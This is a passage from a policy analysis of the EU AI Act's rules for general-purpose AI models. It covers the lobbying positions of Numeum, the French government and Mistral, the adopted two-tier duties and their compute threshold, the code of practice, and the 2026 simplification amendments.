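|---|---|---|---|
| Codes of conduct | Proposed none in its 2023 documents | Wanted codes in place of legal requirements on models | No known proposal; Mensch opposed rules for models as such |
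| Transparency | Preferred information-sharing in high-risk uses; in November signed a statement for limiting model rules to transparency | A compulsory model card for every foundation model | Mensch objected in 2024 to any duty to disclose business secrets |
| Sanctions | No known position | None at first, possible after repeated breaches | No known position |
| Size thresholds | Signed a statement rejecting a tier for the most capable models | Rejected tiers in November 2023; accepted them in February 2024 with regular updates | In 2026 O rejected computing thresholds but accepted the number of users as a criterion |
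| Copyright | Wanted it kept out of the AI Act | Absent from the joint paper; later secured a recital on business secrecy | In 2026 Mensch complained that copyright, data protection and AI rules overlap |

Numeum was closest to the French government on thresholds and furthest from it on copyright. The government was more specific than Numeum about transparency. Mobile World Live was broadly right to report that the signatories of the DIGITALEUROPE statement, including Numeum, had backed the three governments' proposal. However, the signatories endorsed limiting obligations to transparency, while the governments' codes were also meant to secure models against abuse and might eventually have carried sanctions, so Numeum's signature is not evidence that it wanted mandatory self-regulation.

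The resemblance also does not show that the three worked together. In March 2023, some weeks before Mistral existed, Bitkom and Numeum first argued that risk arises only in a specific use. Many others held the same view. Minutes of a meeting with the Commission that month show Microsoft asking for rules on "the risk of the applications and not on the technology", according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023). In mid-November the main French and German employers' federations, MEDEF and BDI, wrote to the negotiators to oppose two-tier regulation, Table.Media (2023) reported.

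Dassault Systèmes had a seat on the government's AI committee, and one of its executives handled European affairs on Numeum's board. Numeum publicly supported the member states' moves five days after the joint paper. Yet on 27 November it called for cooperation to build "a coherent and protective French position" on copyright, which suggests that it did not think the government had one. No known document shows Numeum planning its campaign with either the government or Mistral.

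### Who gained from lighter rules

Critics thought the beneficiaries were mostly American. Corporate Europe Observatory argued that regulating only applications would leave the largest developers almost unregulated and shift the work of compliance to the firms that deploy their models. It counted 97 meetings on AI between senior Commission officials and outside groups in 2023, 84 of them with companies or trade associations. In February 2024 Microsoft announced a €15 million investment in Mistral and a deal to distribute its models. People involved in the negotiations recalled that the American companies had lobbied less towards the end, and Corporate Europe Observatory concluded that Mistral had done their "dirty work". Green members of the Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had served as a front for Microsoft. The timing is suspicious, but Corporate Europe Observatory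 gave no evidence that Microsoft and Mistral were already negotiating in November 2023.

The American companies did not all want what France wanted, either. In a paper of 13 October, Microsoft asked for rules that covered only the most capable models, which would have burdened its partner OpenAI and spared Mistral. Google was more hostile to tiers. Corporate Europe Observatory wrote that Google wanted the tier for advanced models rejected, but Google's *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023) specifically calls for rejecting the tier for general-purpose systems in wide use. Microsoft had a seat on Numeum's board, yet Numeum signed a statement against a tier for the most capable models a month after Microsoft had asked for one, so Numeum was evidently not just repeating Microsoft's position.

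The governments' defenders explained the position more simply, saying that Europe needed room for its own developers. Fortune pointed to Germany's support for Aleph Alpha, a start-up with funding from SAP and Bosch, and France's support for Mistral. Fixed compliance costs do weigh more on small companies. In *Audition, ouverte à la presse, de M. Arthur Mensch* (Assemblée nationale, 2026), Mensch told the same parliamentary inquiry that Mistral employed five people on compliance. He said that Mistral could now afford them but that a new entrepreneur might be frightened off, and he thought that technology regulation favours big companies.

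That is a good argument against heavy duties on every model, but it does not explain why France opposed the two-tier plan, which would have put the heavier duties on companies much larger than Mistral. France may have feared that its own developers would cross a fixed threshold as they grew, and its later insistence on regular updates is consistent with this. Without such a fear, opposing the tiers protected OpenAI and Google more than it protected French developers.

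On 30 November, the German AI Association (2023), which represents more than 400 start-ups and smaller firms, defended European developers but still supported legal obligations for them. It agreed with the three governments that the law should focus on high-risk applications, rejected tiers based on computing power, and thought existing law dealt adequately with copyright. But it asked for a clear list of minimum requirements for a clearly defined set of model developers.

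It drew the opposite conclusion about start-ups, arguing that Mistral and Aleph Alpha might lose customers if the rules for models were weak. It reasoned that a firm building a high-risk product on a poorly documented model carries a legal liability it cannot manage. The firm will therefore prefer a developer rich enough to promise compensation if something goes wrong, which few European start-ups can do. Numeum had as much reason as the German association to worry about downstream firms, but it did not ask for such a list.

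### Mistral's view of the finished law

Mensch accepted the AI Act fairly quickly. In early 2024 he told *Le Monde* that the final version was "perfectly manageable", though he still opposed any duty to reveal trade secrets. In March 2025, *EU's AI regulation is far from ideal but is 'workable'* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that he still considered the law premature and too focused on technology, but said that regulation was "in a workable state" and that the fragmented European market was a bigger problem. Mistral took part in the workshops for model providers during the drafting of the code of practice, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, and it signed the finished code in 2025.

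## The rules as adopted and Numeum's response

The AI Act, which Mistral came to regard as workable, places duties on general-purpose models whatever their use. Numeum had urged legislators not to do this. According to the European Parliament's *Législation sur l’intelligence artificielle* (2024), members adopted the Act on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. The Council approved it in May. Cigref and Numeum's *Guide de mise en œuvre de l’AI Act* (2025) later described the duties in practical terms. Cigref is an association of large French companies and public bodies that use digital technology, so the guide is meant for buyers of AI as well as sellers.

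### What every GPAI provider must do

Article 53 of the AI Act gives the provider of any GPAI model four duties:

- write technical documentation of the model and keep it up to date, so that the authorities can ask for it;
- give information and documentation to firms that want to build the model into their own systems;
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes detecting and respecting rightsholders' opt-outs;
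- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training.

A provider based outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it. The representative checks that the documentation exists, keeps a copy for ten years and answers the authorities' questions.

This is much less than the Parliament wanted in Article 28b. For ordinary GPAI models, the adopted rules drop that article's duties on risk reduction, biased training data, quality management and registration. In the recruitment example, the toolmaker is now legally entitled to information about the model's capabilities and limits. But the lower-tier rules still have the weakness of a pure information duty, because they do not clearly require a developer that never looked for bias against women to start looking.

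Open-source models are further exempt from the first two duties and from the duty to appoint a representative. To qualify, the licence must let anyone use, modify and redistribute the model, and the developer must publish the model's parameters, its architecture and information on its use. The copyright policy and the training summary are still required. The reasoning is that a firm can examine an open model for itself but can learn little about the training data from the published parameters.

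### The upper tier and its threshold

Providers of GPAI models with systemic risk have all the duties in Article 53 and four more under Article 55. They must evaluate the model using standardised methods, including adversarial testing (red-teaming). They must also assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents to the AI Office (the Commission's supervisory unit for these models), and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. The open-source exemption from documentation does not apply to these models.

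The Act defines systemic risk as a risk, specific to the most capable models, that can spread widely along the value chain and significantly affect the EU market, either through the model's reach or through foreseeable harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. A model falls into the systemic-risk tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", or if the Commission designates it, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. The Spanish presidency had proposed the number of registered business users as an automatic trigger, but it became one of the factors the Commission considers when it designates a model.

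Because capability is hard to measure directly, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating point operations in total. That is a tenth of the figure in the presidency's November draft. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition, or of learning that the model will meet it. The provider can then argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk.

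A rule of thumb gives a fair estimate of the computation for most language models:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's adjustable numbers, and tokens are the pieces of words it processes in training. The factor of 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token, with about two to process the token and about four to calculate how to adjust the parameter.

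Take a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text:

6 × (1 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24

This is just below the threshold. With 400 billion parameters and the same text, the result is 3.6 × 10^25, more than three times the threshold. The smaller model would also cross it if its developer used about 16.7 trillion tokens, 11% more. The law treats the number as a presumption and lets the Commission change it because models do not become dangerous at that exact point.

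Cigref and Numeum made two mistakes in explaining this tier. They described the threshold as operations *per second*, which measures a computer's speed, but the law counts the total operations used in training. A computer performing 10^18 operations per second would need about 104 days to train the smaller model above. They also wrote that open-source providers need no EU representative even when their models pose systemic risk, but Article 54(6) does not exempt those providers. A non-European developer who followed this advice could break the law.

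### Numeum's demands beside the result

The table covers the demands in the documents Numeum published or signed in 2023, including those on other parts of the Act.

| Demand and who made it | Adopted rule | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Regulate general-purpose AI only in high-risk uses (Numeum and Bitkom) | Duties on every GPAI model, whatever its use | Refused |
| Limit rules for foundation models to transparency (33 associations, including Numeum) | Mostly so in the lower tier; testing, risk reduction and security in the upper | Partly met |
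| No category of "very capable" or "high-impact" models (33 associations) | Systemic-risk tier with a computing threshold | Refused |
| Have developers inform the final provider (Numeum and Bitkom) | Article 53 requires it, except for open-source models without systemic risk | Met |
| Let firms divide responsibilities by contract, within the law (Numeum and Bitkom) | They can, but a contract cannot remove a legal duty | Met |
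| Keep copyright out of the Act (Numeum alone, and with Bitkom) | Copyright policy and public training summary | Refused |
| Keep the environment and the rule of law out (Numeum and Bitkom) | Both are among the Act's aims; developers document energy use but need not cut it | Partly met |
| Define AI as systems that learn (Numeum and Bitkom) | Simple rule-based software is out, but some logic-based systems stay in | Partly met |
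| Exempt listed high-risk systems that pose no real risk (Numeum and Bitkom) | Exemption under set conditions, but never for systems that profile people | Partly met |
| Keep generative AI off the high-risk list (Numeum and Bitkom) | It is not on the list | Met |
| Add no separate assessment of fundamental rights (Numeum and Bitkom) | Public bodies and some private users of high-risk systems must carry one out | Partly met |
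| Avoid stricter national rules (Numeum alone, and with Bitkom) | Uniform EU rules, with room for national protection of workers | Partly met |
| Remove overlaps with sectoral laws (33 associations) | Relief for machinery in 2026 | Partly met |
| Simple requirements and support for small firms (Numeum alone) | Some simplified procedures and priority access to supervised test environments | Partly met |

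Numeum lost on the principle that mattered most to it but did better on the content of the rules, because the lower tier consists largely of the information duties it had named as its second choice. The main exception is the copyright policy, which requires developers to act on opt-outs as well as disclose information.

The outcome on the definition of AI is less clear-cut. Recital 12 of the European Parliament and Council's *Règlement sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2024) excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people, which is most of what Numeum and Bitkom had in mind. But it includes systems that draw inferences from encoded knowledge, an older branch of AI that involves no learning.

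The exemption for listed systems would probably not help the recruitment toolmaker. It covers narrow procedural or preparatory tasks, such as sorting applications by date. A tool that evaluates candidates using their personal data is profiling them, so it remains high-risk.

In the contracts volume of its *Guide de mise en œuvre de l'AI Act* (2025), Numeum suggests that the parties could state whether a system contains a GPAI model and whether that model poses systemic risk. A company building a tool with the model would then know from the start which duties its supplier has.

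### From copyright opponent to author of a guide

Numeum is not known to have reacted publicly to the political deal of December 2023 or to the votes of 2024. Its earliest known comment on the adopted GPAI rules came in June 2024 and concerned only copyright. In *La propriété intellectuelle à l’heure de l’intelligence artificielle générative* (2024), Numeum wrote that the Act's transparency rules reinforced rightsholders' ability to opt out of text and data mining. It now thought that these rules and the 2019 copyright directive could together form a "robust" legal framework without holding back generative AI in Europe. Seven months earlier, it had insisted that copyright had no place in the Act.

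In the paper, Numeum also acknowledged, as it had not in the 2023 declaration, that rightsholders cannot exercise their rights effectively without knowing whether developers are using their works. It presented the public summary as an answer to that problem. Numeum still doubted whether anyone could verify that developers respected opt-outs in every case, but it expected technical standards to help more than new legislation.

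Numeum then focused on the template for the summary, which the AI Office had yet to write. It wanted a form that was technically feasible, did not overburden developers, protected trade secrets and still told rightsholders enough to exercise their opt-out. These aims conflict, because a list of every work would serve authors best but would also show competitors how a developer assembled its data. The Commission's template of July 2025 was a compromise. Developers name their main datasets and list the most heavily used tenth of the web domains they collected content from, with a shorter list for small firms. A novelist can learn from this that a developer copied a large website, but usually not whether it copied a particular book.

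Numeum also worried that if more European rightsholders opted out, developers would have to buy licences, and start-ups could afford fewer of them than large companies. The supply of European-language text might shrink too, leaving models more dependent on English. Better transparency would not remove these concerns. Numeum nevertheless called licensing agreements legitimate and did not ask legislators to weaken the opt-out.

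Numeum and Cigref published their guide in January 2025. In the introduction, they wrote that the common description of the AI Act as a brake on innovation needed qualifying. They called the law a "significant opportunity" for all organisations, because early compliance could make a company more credible with customers in Europe and elsewhere. Thibault de Tersant, Numeum's vice-president for European affairs, co-led the working group with three others, and four law firms advised it.

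The compliance guide explains the GPAI duties without assessing whether they are justified. Such a guide has to persuade companies that compliance is worthwhile, so this one does not show that Numeum has changed its mind about regulating models. Cigref and Numeum also promised to report members' difficulties to the Commission and the French economy ministry's enterprise department, and to propose solutions. Numeum's *Sommet pour l’action sur l’IA* (2025), a press release of 28 January, named regulatory simplification among the measures that would speed up AI adoption.

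### The dispute over the code of practice

The Act leaves much of the detail to the code of practice, which GPAI providers can use to show that they meet their obligations. Independent experts drafted the code in several rounds under the AI Office. In April 2025, after the third draft, Numeum, Bitkom and 13 other associations signed a joint letter, *A Code of Practice that works for Europe* (2025). They accepted that the Act had carefully balanced innovation and safeguards, and considered the draft an encouraging step, but made two complaints.

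The letter complained that the requirements and reporting obligations remained "heavy and complicated" while the Commission was promising simpler regulation, but it did not identify any measure to remove. Its more specific complaint was that firms that fine-tune a GPAI model (train it further on their own data) or otherwise modify it did not know whether they would become GPAI providers themselves. This uncertainty directly affected Numeum's members, many of which adapt other companies' models.

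The final code, published on 10 July 2025, partly answered the first complaint. ActuIA, a French news site on AI, describes it as a non-binding document with three chapters, on transparency, copyright and the safety of advanced models. The safety chapter is the longest, but it applies only to providers of models with systemic risk, so most European developers can ignore it. The drafters cut the number of safety commitments from 16 in the third draft to 10 in the final version, partly by merging them. Large developers still have to write safety frameworks, report on each model and, in many cases, bring in outside evaluators. The associations never said how light a code would have to be, so nobody can say whether this one satisfied them.

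Cigref and Numeum wrote in their guide that signatories of the code would have a presumption of conformity, but the Act reserves that presumption for compliance with harmonised technical standards.

The Commission clearly answered the second complaint in guidelines published on 18 July 2025. A firm that modifies a GPAI model normally becomes a GPAI provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Even then, its documentation and training summary need to cover only what it changed, unless the result is a model with systemic risk, in which case the heavier duties apply too.

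Suppose the recruitment toolmaker fine-tunes the 100-billion-parameter model from the earlier calculation on 100 million tokens of CVs and job descriptions. By the same rule of thumb, this takes 6 × 10^19 operations. The threshold, a third of the computation used in the original training, is 3 × 10^24 operations, or 50,000 times as much. The toolmaker would have to train on about 5 trillion tokens to reach it, which no firm of 50 people is likely to do. If a modifier cannot find out how much computation the original training took, the guidelines set the threshold at a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other.

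The computing threshold removes most of the uncertainty for small firms but somewhat weakens safety. A little fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards, so the amount of computation is a poor measure of how much more dangerous a modified model has become. The 33 associations had dismissed this kind of measure in 2023, when legislators wanted to apply it to the largest developers. Here it protects Numeum's members, who benefit from its simplicity. The Commission was already consulting on the guidelines that spring, so the letter may have had little to do with the outcome.

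### Simplification and the rules in force now

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the AI Act as part of the Digital Omnibus, a wider package on digital law. Numeum welcomed the package on 8 December. In *Digital Omnibus Package* (2025), it described the package as a move from piling up rules to rationalising them, and supported giving companies with high-risk systems more time and mid-sized firms less paperwork. It objected that the "thresholds and triggers for the most stringent obligations" were still too vague for some companies.

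Numeum used that phrase when discussing high-risk systems and how the Act fits with laws on health products, machinery and other sectors, not the 10^25 threshold. The note does not mention the duties of GPAI providers. It is Numeum's latest known comment on the Act, and it suggests that the association's attention had moved away from general-purpose AI.

In March 2026, industry groups pressed for larger changes in the *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus*, published by the European Round Table for Industry (ERT), a group of chief executives. Numeum's signature is unconfirmed because ERT's web version names no signatories. The statement covers high-risk products already subject to sectoral laws and does not propose changes to the GPAI rules. It also repeats the compliance estimate of €319,000, this time correctly presented as the upper figure for a small firm developing a high-risk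 system.

The European Parliament approved the amendments on 16 June 2026, and they entered into force on 27 July as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. The largest change is a delay for high-risk systems. The Parliament's *Simplification de la mise en œuvre de règles harmonisées sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those used as safety components in regulated products. The Parliament's summary lists no change to the duties of GPAI providers. An unofficial guide to the law, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, reports that the amendments rolled back nothing already in force.

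The two tiers therefore still stand. The GPAI rules have applied since 2 August 2025 to models released from that date, and providers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to CDBF's *Règlement européen sur l’Intelligence artificielle* (2024), a Swiss timeline of the Act. Under the Act's original timetable, the Commission's power to fine GPAI providers began on 2 August 2026, and the Parliament's summary of the amendments mentions no postponement. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

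The amendments affect products built on these models. The AI Office now has exclusive authority over an AI system when the same company, or companies in the same group, developed both the system and its underlying GPAI model, though national authorities keep some cases where a sector has its own supervisor. A developer's own chatbot will therefore usually fall under the AI Office, while a product built on another company's model stays with a national authority. The AI Office can inspect remotely or on site. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, an explanation by the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS, adds that providers of systems on the market before 2 August 2026 get more time to label synthetic text, images, audio and video.

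The timetable reverses the order of priorities Numeum proposed in 2023. Developers of new models have had legal duties since August 2025, but a firm that turns such a model into a tool for ranking job applicants has until December 2027 to meet the high-risk requirements.
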